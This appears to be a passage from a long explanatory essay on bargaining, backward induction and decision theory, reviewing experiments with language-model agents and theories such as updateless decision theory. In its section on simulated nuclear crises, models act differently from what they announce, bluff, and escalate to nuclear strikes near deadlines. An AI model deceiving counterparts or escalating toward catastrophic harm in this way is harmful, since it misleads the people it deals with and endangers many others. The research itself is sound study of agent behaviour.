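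The models' explanations mostly cite the risk of refusal. Mistral advised a person to keep $1 out of $10 and offer $9 to an AI. Even if the AI was certain to accept $9, the person would earn more on average by offering it than by proposing an even split only if the AI had less than a 20% chance of accepting the even split. GPT-5 Mini instead wrote that a rational responder would accept anything above zero, so an offer of 1% was enough. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such explanations do not show how a model arrived at its offer.

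They also found that the models made mistakes in game theory, such as appealing to tit for tat in a one-round game. Another of their examples, some models' claim that a very generous split is a Nash equilibrium, is less clearly a mistake. Such a split is a Nash equilibrium if the responder would refuse anything less, though it is not subgame perfect.

Four of the six models offered more to a human than to an AI. The difference was 27 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 for GPT-5 Mini. Gemma offered humans 24 points less. A proposer that expects people to refuse low offers and AI agents to accept them has reason to offer an AI less. But Llama 3.3 70B also changed its offer based on whom it was playing for. It gave away nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but advised people to offer only about 20%. Backward induction can't justify this change, because the responder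 faces the same choice either way.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested whether ten models acting as proposers took the possibility of refusal into account. They compared the ultimatum game, in which the other player can refuse the offer, with the dictator game, in which the other player must accept it. The possibility of refusal can give a proposer reason to offer more, but never less.

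Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot refuse: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and, except at the highest stakes, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The others, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more in the dictator game. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the textbook prediction, giving almost nothing in the dictator game and most often offering a single rupee in the ultimatum game. It was also the only model that wrote out its reasoning before answering, and that reasoning explicitly covered how little it could offer without being refused. The other nine models' offers may therefore reflect how they respond by default more than how well they can reason about the game.

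Generosity of this kind costs the proposer money but would not cause a war. If A demanded 0.5 of the good instead of 0.7 in the one-offer game, B would accept and get more than backward induction predicts. An agent that expected B to accept almost anything would be more dangerous if B cared about fairness.

### Bargaining with private information

The one-offer game with an unknown cost of war requires a harder prediction, because A has to consider what each possible kind of B would accept. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a commercial version of this problem with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer bargain over a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knows whether demand for the goods will be high, averaging 80 units, or low, averaging 40. The two take turns making offers for up to ten rounds. Each round of delay reduces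 what they get, and they get nothing if they never agree.

Liang and Xu worked out a perfect Bayesian equilibrium for comparison. In it, a seller who moves first makes an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts immediately. A low-demand buyer refuses it and makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts in round 2. If the buyer moves first, the two agree in round 1. Agreement takes 1.25 rounds on average. The prompts gave the models all the payoffs and probabilities needed to find this solution, but not the solution itself.

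Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations. In the main set of 2,160, each model bargained with a copy of itself. The two sides agreed 98.9% of the time but took 2.98 rounds on average. The table compares the companies' strongest, middle and weakest models with the equilibrium. A losing contract leaves at least one side worse off than no deal.

| Models | Gains captured before delay costs | Gains after delay costs | Losing contracts | Average rounds |
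|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0% | 3.25 |
| Middle | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% | 2.93 |
| Weakest | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% | 2.75 |
| Equilibrium | 100% | 96.4% | 0% | 1.25 |

More capable models are clearly better at the last step of the induction, refusing an offer that is worse than nothing. The prompts told the models to refuse such offers, so a model that accepted one had usually miscalculated or failed to follow the instruction. Nearly all the losing contracts involved GPT-4o Mini or Qwen2.5-14B, the only two of the nine models that do not reason before answering. In most of these contracts, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. More capable models also chose better quantities, so they captured more of the possible gains before delay costs.

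Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, found that five models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely accepted losing deals. In 15,000 negotiations over the price of a product, the buyer had a secret maximum and the seller a secret minimum. When some price would have benefited both, each model accepted a losing price less than 1% of the time. When no such price existed, buyers accepted a losing price at most 0.4% of the time and sellers at most 2.3%. This test was easier than Liang and Xu's because the models only had to compare a price with a limit, and the prompt required them to calculate their payoff before accepting.

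More capable models did not settle any closer to the equilibrium timing. The strongest models took the longest on average, but not at every company. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took 2.68 rounds, fewer than GPT-4o Mini's 3.40, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 3.75, more than Qwen2.5-14B's 2.48. GPT-5.2 settled sooner with more reasoning effort, which suggests that at least some of the delay came from not finding a good offer quickly.

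Some of the delay was profitable, however. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5 Mini, it earned an average of $931 in an average of 2.46 rounds. With the roles reversed, GPT-5 Mini earned an average of $680 in an average of 2.03 rounds. Holding out reduces the two sides' combined gains, but an agent may still benefit if the other side gives in first.

The models also divided the gains more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When the buyer was impatient and the seller patient, the buyer's equilibrium share was about 13%, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer was the patient one, its equilibrium share was 91%, but buyers got 71%. Buyers did get more when they were the patient side, as the equilibrium predicts. Stronger and weaker models differed little in how they divided the gains.

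Playing closer to the equilibrium did not make a model a better bargainer either. When the three companies' strongest models bargained with one another, Gemini 3 Pro won the largest share of the gains, even though its results as a buyer were the furthest from the equilibrium. It opened with very high demands, and its opponents conceded more than they would in equilibrium.

The models' offers and reasoning show where they departed from equilibrium. A seller who moves first should aim its offer at the high-demand buyer, but the models proposed 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand. They understood more of the game as buyers. High-demand buyers sometimes pretended to have low demand, as the theory predicts, and low-demand buyers rarely misrepresented their demand. But high-demand buyers did not pretend more often when their level of patience gave them more reason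 to.

A state that habitually aimed for the middle would do badly in a crisis. In the earlier example, B's cost of war was either 0.1 or 0.3, and A could demand 0.7 safely or gamble on 0.9. If A demands 0.8 instead, a low-cost B still fights, and a high-cost B concedes less than it would have if A had demanded 0.9. If the chance of a high cost is 0.6, A expects only 0.68, compared with 0.7 from the safe demand and 0.74 from the gamble. In Liang and Xu's game, a badly aimed offer usually leads to another round of bargaining, whereas A's demand of 0.8 carries a 40% chance of war.

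Training can change how hard a model bargains, though not always in the way developers want. Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, first by having them imitate examples of good bargaining and then by rewarding them for results. Imitation roughly doubled the models' share of the gains, but they reached fewer deals. The rewards then restored the number of deals but eroded the increase in share. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A developer who rewarded an agent for avoiding war might likewise produce one that concedes too much.

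### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announced intention, and could be anything from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally, a random accident replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

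Both sides moved at the same time because Payne wanted the models to face real uncertainty and thought that taking turns would reduce a crisis to a simple backward induction problem. With this design, there is no exact solution to compare the models' choices with.

The games also differ from crisis bargaining models in what the players could gain, because every game produced a winner. A language model that cared only about winning would have had no reason to settle for a share, so there would have been no bargaining range. This may be why no model chose any of the eight concessions on offer, even when it was losing badly. Payne suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to learn to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous for their reputation.

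Payne measured credibility by whether a model's actions matched its announcements, which is not the game-theoretic sense of the term, and the models judged each other in much the same way. GPT-5.2 was very consistent by this standard. In games without a deadline, it announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents escalated with little fear of a response. It lost all four of these games against other models, despite having more nuclear weapons.

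Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At the middle levels, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. Its opponents could see this record but did not adjust. Nuclear threats and attacks seldom made opponents retreat. They de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that Payne could follow up.

Consistency alone did not determine how dangerous a game became. Two copies of Claude rated each other highly credible and were using nuclear weapons by turn 4, while two copies of GPT-5.2 with similarly high ratings went 40 turns without using any. These are single games, but they fit the idea that an opponent's reliability is reassuring only if its behavior is peaceful.

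Twelve of the games had a known last turn, and GPT-5.2 escalated much further in them. On Payne's escalation scale, which runs up to 1,000, the median of its highest point in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It won six of its eight deadline games against other models. Half of the deadline games ended within two turns of the deadline, and two ended on the final turn with a knockout nuclear strike.

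Attacking at the end fits the first step of backward induction, but the attacked models' forecasts suggest that they had not taken this step. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had not carried out a nuclear threat, which Claude took as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude predicted that GPT-5.2 would make a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic attack and won.

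On the last turn of another game, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted a conventional offensive. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a large series of nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war. An opponent that reasoned from the end would have considered what GPT-5.2 could gain on the last turn, and put less weight on how it behaved when its actions could still affect later turns. Similarly, in the chain-store game, an ordinary store that has fought every earlier rival gives in to the last one.

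It is hard to know how much of this the deadlines caused, because they came with particular stories, such as fear of a first strike or the collapse of a regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effects of the two. Chupilkin's comparison is cleaner because he changed only what the models knew about the end of the game, but his game is much further from a real crisis.

### Agents with a built-in solver

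A developer who does not trust a language model to reason backward can give the agent a program that does. *Game-Theoretic Solvers with Bayesian Opponent Modeling and Moral Rhetoric Framing for GLEE* (Arnold, 2026) describes such an agent, which competed in GLEE, a contest in which agents play bargaining and other economic games against people and AI opponents. Its solver decides what to offer and accept, and a language model writes the accompanying messages.

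The bargaining game has alternating offers, and the money loses value with each round. If the game has a known last round, the solver works back from it. If there is no limit, it uses a version of Rubinstein's solution in which the two sides may differ in patience. When a round of delay cuts the money's value to a fraction δA for the proposer and δB for the responder, the proposer's share is

(1 − δB)/(1 − δAδB).

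With both fractions at 0.9, the proposer gets 0.53, as before. If the responder's fraction rises to 0.95, the proposer's share drops to about 0.34, because the responder loses less by waiting.

Arnold found that the exact solution often worked badly against real opponents. When delay reduces payoffs only slightly, the proposer's share swings from one extreme to the other with the number of rounds left, as in the earlier example of alternating offers. Few opponents would accept almost nothing because of how many rounds remain. Arnold's agent therefore moves the share towards the solution for bargaining with no limit on rounds, except near the deadline. Where the formulas can still produce extreme demands, it keeps its share between 30% and 70%.

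The agent also has special rules for the last two rounds before a deadline. It copies the opponent's most recent position instead of holding out for the theoretical share, and at its last chance it accepts any offer that leaves it with something. Accepting such an offer follows from backward induction, but copying the opponent does not.

The solver takes the opponent's patience, δB, as an input, and the agent has to estimate it from the opponent's offers. In one game, a single odd offer raised the estimate from 0.82 to 0.92, and the agent went from a fair opening to a large concession. Arnold then made the agent react less to any one offer. In simulations, the finished agent averaged a bargaining score of 0.47 against an opponent that played the theoretical optimum, but only 0.01 against one that never conceded.

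Arnold's agent finished 55th of 198 teams in the competition, and its bargaining rating peaked just below the median. A perfect calculation evidently gives an agent little advantage against opponents who have not made the same calculation.

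## The case that ideal agents choose policies, not moves

Even a perfect solver would get B only 0.3 in the one-offer game, because A has no reason to expect an agent that always makes the best choice available at the time to refuse a low offer. On the third view, an ideal agent would avoid this weakness by choosing the policy with the best overall results, given how others respond to it, and following it even when a different act would give a better result at that point.

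The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem behind this view, which is that a series of choices can serve someone badly even though each choice seems to serve them well. Philosophers have studied this problem through cases in which an agent benefits from being the kind that will later do something harmful to itself.

### A promise and a threat

One of these cases comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She can't enforce the promise, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once the agent is in the city, it gains nothing by paying. An agent that reasons backward knows this in advance, so it cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves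 it behind.

Suppose dying is as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. An agent that would pay expects to lose about $11,000, mostly because of the 1% chance that the driver misjudges it. An agent that would not pay expects to lose $990,000.

A threat can create the same problem, except that the agent hopes never to carry it out. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) imagined a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because leaks or spies would probably expose a bluff. But if the attack came anyway, the country would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people.

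Kavka concluded that it could be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. He also argued that a rational and moral agent could not form the intention. To intend something rationally, an agent must be moved by reasons for doing it, and here the only good reasons are for having the intention. The country's leaders could vow to retaliate, but Kavka thought they would only be trying to intend it.

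Lewis (1984) noted in *Devil's Bargains* that forming the intention may also be wrong because it is too risky, because it is unlikely to succeed, or because there are better ways to deter the attack.

### From constrained maximisation to updateless decision theory

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could both form such an intention and act on it. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he compared a straightforward maximiser, which always does what is best for it at the time, with a constrained maximiser, which cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate, even if it could gain by cheating them. The constrained maximiser does better if others can tell the two apart well enough, because they are then willing to deal with it. Gauthier concluded that it is rational to be a constrained maximiser and therefore to act like one. He had already applied similar reasoning to nuclear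 deterrence in 1984, arguing that it is rational to retaliate if it is rational to adopt a policy of retaliating.

Gauthier later abandoned his view about threats. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that an agent should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had never made the plan. The hitchhiker should still pay, because losing $1,000 is better than dying. A country that has failed to deter an attack should not retaliate, because retaliating would leave it worse off than if it had never made the threat.

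In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), Edward McClennen developed a more general theory of plans, which he called resolute choice. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan it can expect to follow. This is backward induction applied to one's own future choices. A resolute chooser picks the best plan and carries it out because it adopted that plan, even if it would otherwise prefer to do something else by then.

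In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asked how to program an AI to make decisions. One of his examples was counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that has seen heads gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average if the predictor is never wrong, compared with nothing for a policy of refusing.

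Under Dai's updateless decision theory, the agent should pay. This goes further than Gauthier's 1994 rule, because an agent that pays after heads is $100 worse off than it would have been without the policy. To justify paying, it has to count the $10,000 it would have won if the coin had landed tails.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the rule formally. Let f be a policy, which assigns an output to every input the agent might receive. Let E be a complete history of what might happen, U(E) its value to the agent, and M(f, E) the probability the agent gives to that history if it follows f. The expected value of the policy is

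EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) U(E),

where the sum covers every possible history. The agent finds the policy f* with the highest expected value before considering any input. When it receives an input X, it returns f*(X). The input tells the agent which part of the policy to apply, but it does not lead the agent to recalculate which policy is best.

Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chose the best output for each input separately, and he changed it because an agent using it could fail to coordinate with itself. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which the agent sees a coin toss and chooses $10 or $20, but gets the money only if it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. An agent that considers each result separately might take $10 after heads because it expects to take $10 after tails, and vice versa. An agent that chooses the whole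 policy at once takes $20 whichever way the coin lands.

In functional decision theory, the agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. If someone else predicts the agent by computing the same function, their prediction would change with the output. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with two older theories. In causal decision theory, the agent considers only what its act would cause. In evidential decision theory, it prefers the act that would be the best news about the world.

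Newcomb's problem illustrates the difference. One box contains $1,000, and a closed box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put the million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that one. A causal decision theorist takes both, because the contents can no longer change and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the closed one. Functional and evidential decision theorists take only the closed box. They get $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for agents that take both.

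Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their formula for single acts, but they prefer a version that chooses policies. Functional and updateless agents therefore usually behave alike. They differ mainly in how they predict a choice's consequences. A functional agent changes the output of its decision function in a model of what depends on what. Dai's updateless approach is closer to evidential decision theory, because the agent asks what it would expect to happen given that it chose a certain policy.

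Neither theory is complete. A program gives only one output for a given input, so it is unclear what would follow if it gave another. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, tried to solve this by having the agent search for proofs about the results of each policy. But if the agent can prove that a program will not choose some policy, it can also prove that choosing that policy would lead to the best possible outcome, because anything follows from a contradiction. They showed that this particular failure does not occur when the agent reasons about itself, but they did not find a satisfactory general method.

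### Refusing low offers as a policy

The theories are easier to apply to the one-offer game. Suppose B considers a policy of refusing any share below 0.45. With probability q, A predicts B's policy and adjusts its demand. Otherwise A demands 0.6.

If A predicts the policy, it demands 0.55 and B gets 0.45. If it doesn't, it offers B 0.4, B refuses, and they fight, which is worth 0.3 to B. The policy is therefore worth

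0.45q + 0.3(1 − q).

The alternative is to accept anything at least as good as fighting. B then gets 0.3 if A predicts this and 0.4 if A does not, for an average of

0.3q + 0.4(1 − q).

Refusing low offers is the better policy if q is above 0.4. If q is 0.8, for example, refusing them is worth 0.42 to B, compared with 0.32 for accepting them.

These are only two of the policies available to B, and an updateless agent would compare them all. The table shows B's average payoff for four different minimum shares.

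| B's minimum share | q = 0.2 | q = 0.6 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (backward induction) | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With these numbers, B's best minimum is either 0.4 or 0.5, never 0.45. If q is below 0.5, B should insist on 0.4, which it gets without fighting whether or not A predicts the policy. If q is above 0.5, B should insist on 0.5, the most A would give up to avoid a war. B then gets everything the two sides save by not fighting, which would have gone to A under backward induction.

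A minimum of 0.45 makes more sense if B does not know exactly what war would cost A. If the cost were only 0.05, A would fight rather than give up 0.5, but would give up 0.45. B does better with a minimum of 0.45 than with 0.5 if it thinks the chance of this lower cost is more than one in four.

When B refuses an offer of 0.4, it knowingly loses 0.1. This is not a mistake by B's own standard, because B is trying to follow the best policy and already counted this loss when it compared policies. If q is high enough, B gains more from the better offers it gets when A predicts the policy than it loses when A does not.

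According to LessWrong, part of the idea of updateless decision theory is to drop the requirement of subgame perfection. An updateless B carries out its threat even when accepting would leave it better off, so A has reason to take the threat seriously.

### How a policy differs from a commitment

Audience costs can also make B's threat credible, but they do so by making refusal B's best choice once A has made its offer, so backward induction still applies. An updateless B would face no penalty for accepting 0.4, so its policy can bring a better offer only if A knows how B makes decisions.

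Brams and Kilgour, who have modelled deterrence between superpowers, argued that Gauthier's analysis of deterrence makes sense only if a prior commitment guarantees that the retaliator will carry out its threats. If the retaliator has a policy but is still free to abandon it, the other side has to predict what the retaliator will want to do after an attack, which is the original problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it an advantage that a functional decision theorist does what it would have bound itself to do, without needing a binding commitment. An agent that binds itself has to foresee the situation and may have to spend resources on the commitment. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* presents the idea as cooperating with one's past self, which makes it seem less strange without changing what the agent should do.

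A causal decision theorist that can easily and visibly bind itself could get many of the same benefits. If B were such an agent, it would commit to refusing low offers before A forms its prediction, because the commitment would cause A to offer more. How AI agents will bargain may therefore depend more on whether they can make credible commitments than on which decision theory they follow.

The timing still matters, as Soares and Fallenstein show with an example they call retro blackmail. A researcher copies an AI agent's source code, then considers releasing a virus that will cost the researcher and the agent $150 million each unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if the code shows that the agent would pay. The agent can reprogram itself to refuse after the researcher copies the code but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus.

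An agent following causal decision theory would turn down this chance to reprogram itself. It reasons that reprogramming now cannot change what the researcher finds in the old code, and that if the blackmail comes, paying will be cheaper than refusing. It might even pay up to $49 million to avoid being reprogrammed. An updateless agent recognises that the researcher is working out what its own program will decide, so it chooses to refuse, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus.

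### Whether the other side can predict the policy

In the one-offer game, a policy of insisting on more than 0.4 is worthwhile only if q is fairly high. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to deal with good predictors often, because programs are easier to copy, and often easier to predict, than human brains. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of programmers who know their system well enough to predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them.

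But q can be lower than 0.9 even if A can predict B with 90% accuracy, because A also has to make the prediction and change its demand in response. Claude's opponents in Payne's simulated crises, for example, did not adjust to its record. If A ignores what it could learn about B, the policy brings B only the losses from fighting.

The prediction also has to depend on B's own policy. Suppose A expects B to refuse low offers because earlier models from the same developer did. If B decides very differently from those models, accepting 0.4 will not affect what A expected, and B has no reason to refuse. Cases that resemble Newcomb's problem may therefore be less common than supporters of these theories suggest. For instance, a job candidate who resolves to be bold may make a better impression, but the resolution causes that impression in the ordinary way, so a causal decision theorist would also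 resolve to be bold.

### Following the policy after the prediction has failed

Even if the policy was a good one to adopt, it is harder to see why B should refuse 0.4 once A has offered it. Kavka's later toxin puzzle raises the same question. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They receive the money before the afternoon and can keep it without drinking. Levy's *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* rejects two arguments, one of them Gauthier's, that drinking the toxin would be rational because it was rational to intend to drink it. On this view, a reason to have an intention is not a reason to act on it.

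*On Functional Decision Theory*, a philosopher's review of the theory, raises a similar objection using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. If the agent can see the million, taking both boxes guarantees it $1,000 more. People who take only one box usually end up richer, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards an irrational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what agents will do, not to how they reason, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box. They point out that a causal decision theorist would bind itself to take one box if it had the chance. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should be rational to behave predictably as though one had.

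B would lose the benefit of a policy of refusing low offers if it made an exception for cases where A had failed to predict that policy. If B insists on 0.45, an A that predicts this has no reason to offer less, so an offer of 0.4 is a sign that A predicted wrongly or made no prediction. The exception would therefore cover every case in which B was supposed to refuse, and an A that predicted the exception could safely demand more than 0.55.

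An AI agent may have another reason to refuse. If A predicts B by running a copy of it, the B that sees an offer of 0.4 may be the copy, whose answer may determine what A offers the real B. Soares and Fallenstein suggest that an updateless agent acts as if it couldn't tell which of the two it was. Even a causal decision theorist could have reason to refuse if it really couldn't tell and cared about what the real B gets.

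None of this gives a neutral reason to prefer the best policy to the best act. A defender of causal decision theory can agree that B's policy earns more on average and still hold that B should accept 0.4 when it gets the offer. To forecast what AI agents will do, we only need to know which standard they will follow, and an agent could follow either one consistently.

### Which beliefs decide the policy

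An updateless agent chooses its policy using the beliefs it had before its observations, and those beliefs may be badly wrong. Suppose B starts out believing q is 0.9 and so insists on 0.5. If q is really 0.2, B averages 0.34 instead of the 0.4 it could have had.

A policy can allow for learning, but whenever B softens its demands because of what it learns about A, it risks giving A a way to exploit this. Suppose B plans to insist on 0.5 if A turns out to be a good predictor and accept 0.4 otherwise. A could then get a better deal by avoiding learning about B, or by appearing not to have learned anything. But if B ignores what it learns about A, it may end up fighting an opponent that was never going to give in.

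Some critics of updateless decision theory think that no agent can escape this trade-off. The world contains far more than an agent can anticipate, and other agents make this much worse because their plans may depend on the agent's own. Supporters can answer that the agent's initial beliefs should include the possibility that it has overlooked something. This helps, but the agent still has to stop thinking at some point and decide which discoveries it will allow to change its policy. Despite the trade-off, updateless agents with sensible initial beliefs might do very well against most of the opponents they actually meet.

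It is also unclear which of a language model's beliefs would count as its initial ones. The model learns about bargaining, threats and other AI systems during training, before it makes any decision as an agent. If it used everything it had learned by the end of training, it would have a reasonable picture of the world, but by then developers of rival agents might have taken its likely behaviour into account.

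### Whether to give in to threats

Yudkowsky and Soares's own example does not support the claim, sometimes drawn from these theories, that ideal agents would ignore all threats. In the example, a blackmailer has a program that, once run, will publish damaging information about herself and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

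An agent that would pay loses $1,000 every time, while one that would refuse faces the threat only when the blackmailer wrongly predicts that it will pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs an average of $900, so a functional decision theorist refuses even when it has the blackmail letter and knows that the prediction was wrong. If the chance of a wrong prediction is above 0.1%, it pays.

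The required accuracy is so high because carrying out the threat would do a thousand times as much damage as paying. Likewise, if a war would harm a state a thousand times as much as a concession, and a policy of conceding would always bring a demand, then a policy of never conceding is worthwhile only if it leads to war in fewer than one in a thousand cases. If the war would be even worse, the other side would have to misjudge the policy even less often for it to be worthwhile.

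An updateless agent may also give in to a stubborn opponent that it cannot influence. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets that many dollars, and otherwise neither gets anything. The person has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so they write 9 and trust it to respond sensibly. The agent predicts the 9 and writes 1. It loses most of the money because it is better at predicting. (Matters are different when both sides choose policies and each tries to influence the other.)

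Some supporters of policy-level reasoning propose giving in with some probability, low enough that the other side gains nothing by asking for too much. Suppose war is worth 0.5 to A, and B wants A to demand no more than 0.55. If A demands 0.6, B accepts with a probability just below one half. A then gets 0.6 about half the time and war otherwise, for an average just under 0.55, so it has no reason to make the larger demand. B accepts even larger demands less often, with a probability just below one quarter if A demands 0.7.

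This makes B's mistakes less costly. If A fails to predict the policy and demands 0.6, B gets an average of about 0.35, compared with 0.3 if it always refuses. The policy is now worth about

0.45q + 0.35(1 − q),

which is better than accepting everything at least as good as fighting if q is above 0.25. When B always refused, q had to be above 0.4.

However, B has to know what war is worth to A. If A's losses from war were only 0.05, a demand of 0.6 would bring it an average of about 0.575, so A would gain by making the larger demand. The method also fails if B insists on 0.5. A would then get no more than it could by fighting, so if B accepted a larger demand even occasionally, A would gain by making it. When A demands 0.6, the two sides still go to war about half the time.

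### What language models do

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some had an answer that all decision theorists would accept, and others covered points they dispute. Language models' answers to the disputed questions varied considerably from model to model, but each model was fairly consistent across different types of question. Models that did better on the uncontroversial questions tended to give answers that favoured evidential decision theory.

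That is some evidence that more capable models of the time leaned towards taking one box, but it does not show that they would choose policies. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an evidential decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem but refuses to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker once it is safely in the city. By then it knows it has been rescued, so paying would only be evidence that it will have less money. For the same reason, it would accept 0.4 once A had offered it. Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem are better tests of whether a model reasons about policies.

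A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when something is at stake. Some models set high minimums in Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum games, but this is not evidence that they were choosing policies, because they had no particular reason to think the proposer could predict their reply.

A clearer test would show the proposer how a model had responded to low offers in trial runs, and would tell the model beforehand that the proposer would see this. A model that chose policies would refuse low offers in both the trials and the real game. A model that reasoned backward might refuse them in the trials to get a better offer, but it would accept a low offer in the real game, because its answer could no longer affect the offer.

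Training may work against such policies even if they would earn more. Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that agents that learn the value of each act by trial and error, a common form of reinforcement learning, can settle only on policies whose every act is best given what others predict. In Newcomb's problem, this means taking both boxes. The proof does not directly cover the usual methods of training language models, but something similar could happen in the one-offer game. Whenever B accepted 0.4 during training, it would earn 0.1 more than by refusing. If the training rewarded each reply separately, it would teach B to accept, and an A that could predict this would then offer only 0.3. To teach B to refuse, developers would have to reward it for the better offers that its policy brings.

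## What happens when both sides choose policies

In the one-offer game, a policy of refusing low offers helps B only if A predicts it and lowers its demand. But A can have a policy too. Suppose A will fight unless it gets 0.65, and B will fight unless it gets 0.45. The two minimums add up to 1.1, so no division satisfies both. They go to war, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, although both would have preferred any division that gave A between 0.5 and 0.7.

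Each side's policy may still have been the best one given what that side believed. Suppose each side sets either a high or a low minimum before learning the other's, and they split equally anything the two minimums leave over. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B insists on 0.45 | B insists on 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| A insists on 0.65 | 0.5, 0.3 (war) | 0.65, 0.35 |
| A insists on 0.55 | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.6, 0.4 |

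Suppose A believes B will choose the lower minimum with probability r. Insisting on 0.65 is then worth 0.5 + 0.15r to A, and insisting on 0.55 is worth 0.55 + 0.05r, so A should insist on 0.65 if r is above one half. The same calculation applies to B. The game is Chicken with smaller stakes, and the two sides fight if each thinks the other will probably choose the lower minimum.

Updateless agents can get into this war as easily as any others, because neither reconsiders its policy when it finds that the two policies conflict. Backward induction would have prevented the war here, because B would have accepted 0.35 over a war worth 0.3.

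Clifton and colleagues call this kind of failure miscoordination, and list it separately from private information and commitment problems. It can happen even if both sides know each other's strength and costs and can commit to any deal. Clifton and colleagues add that a greater ability to make commitments could make such wars more likely.

### Programs that read each other

The obvious remedy is to let each side see the other's policy. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a computer program that chooses its move. Each program can read the text of the other and choose its move in response.

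In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The programs match, so both cooperate, and each player gets 3 with the payoffs used earlier. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. This is a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

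The same trick works for A and B. Both could submit a program that settles at 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B if the other program is identical, and fights otherwise. If either side submitted a different program, the result would be war, which is worse for that side. But the trick also works for 0.51 and 0.49, or for 0.69 and 0.31. Tennenholtz proved that any outcome the players can produce can be a program equilibrium, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure if the others did their worst. For A and B, that includes every division in the bargaining range.

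Subgame perfection had reduced this range to a single division. Programs make the other divisions possible again, because a program fights when its instructions call for it and its owner cannot reconsider. A and B therefore face their original problem of settling on a division. If A submits the program for 0.65 and B submits the one for 0.55, each program detects that the other is different, and they fight.

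Matching text is also a very fragile test, since two programs that behave identically may differ by a single space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* therefore studies programs that run each other instead of comparing text, so that two programs that act the same are treated the same. This prevents accidental mismatches, but A and B may still want different divisions.

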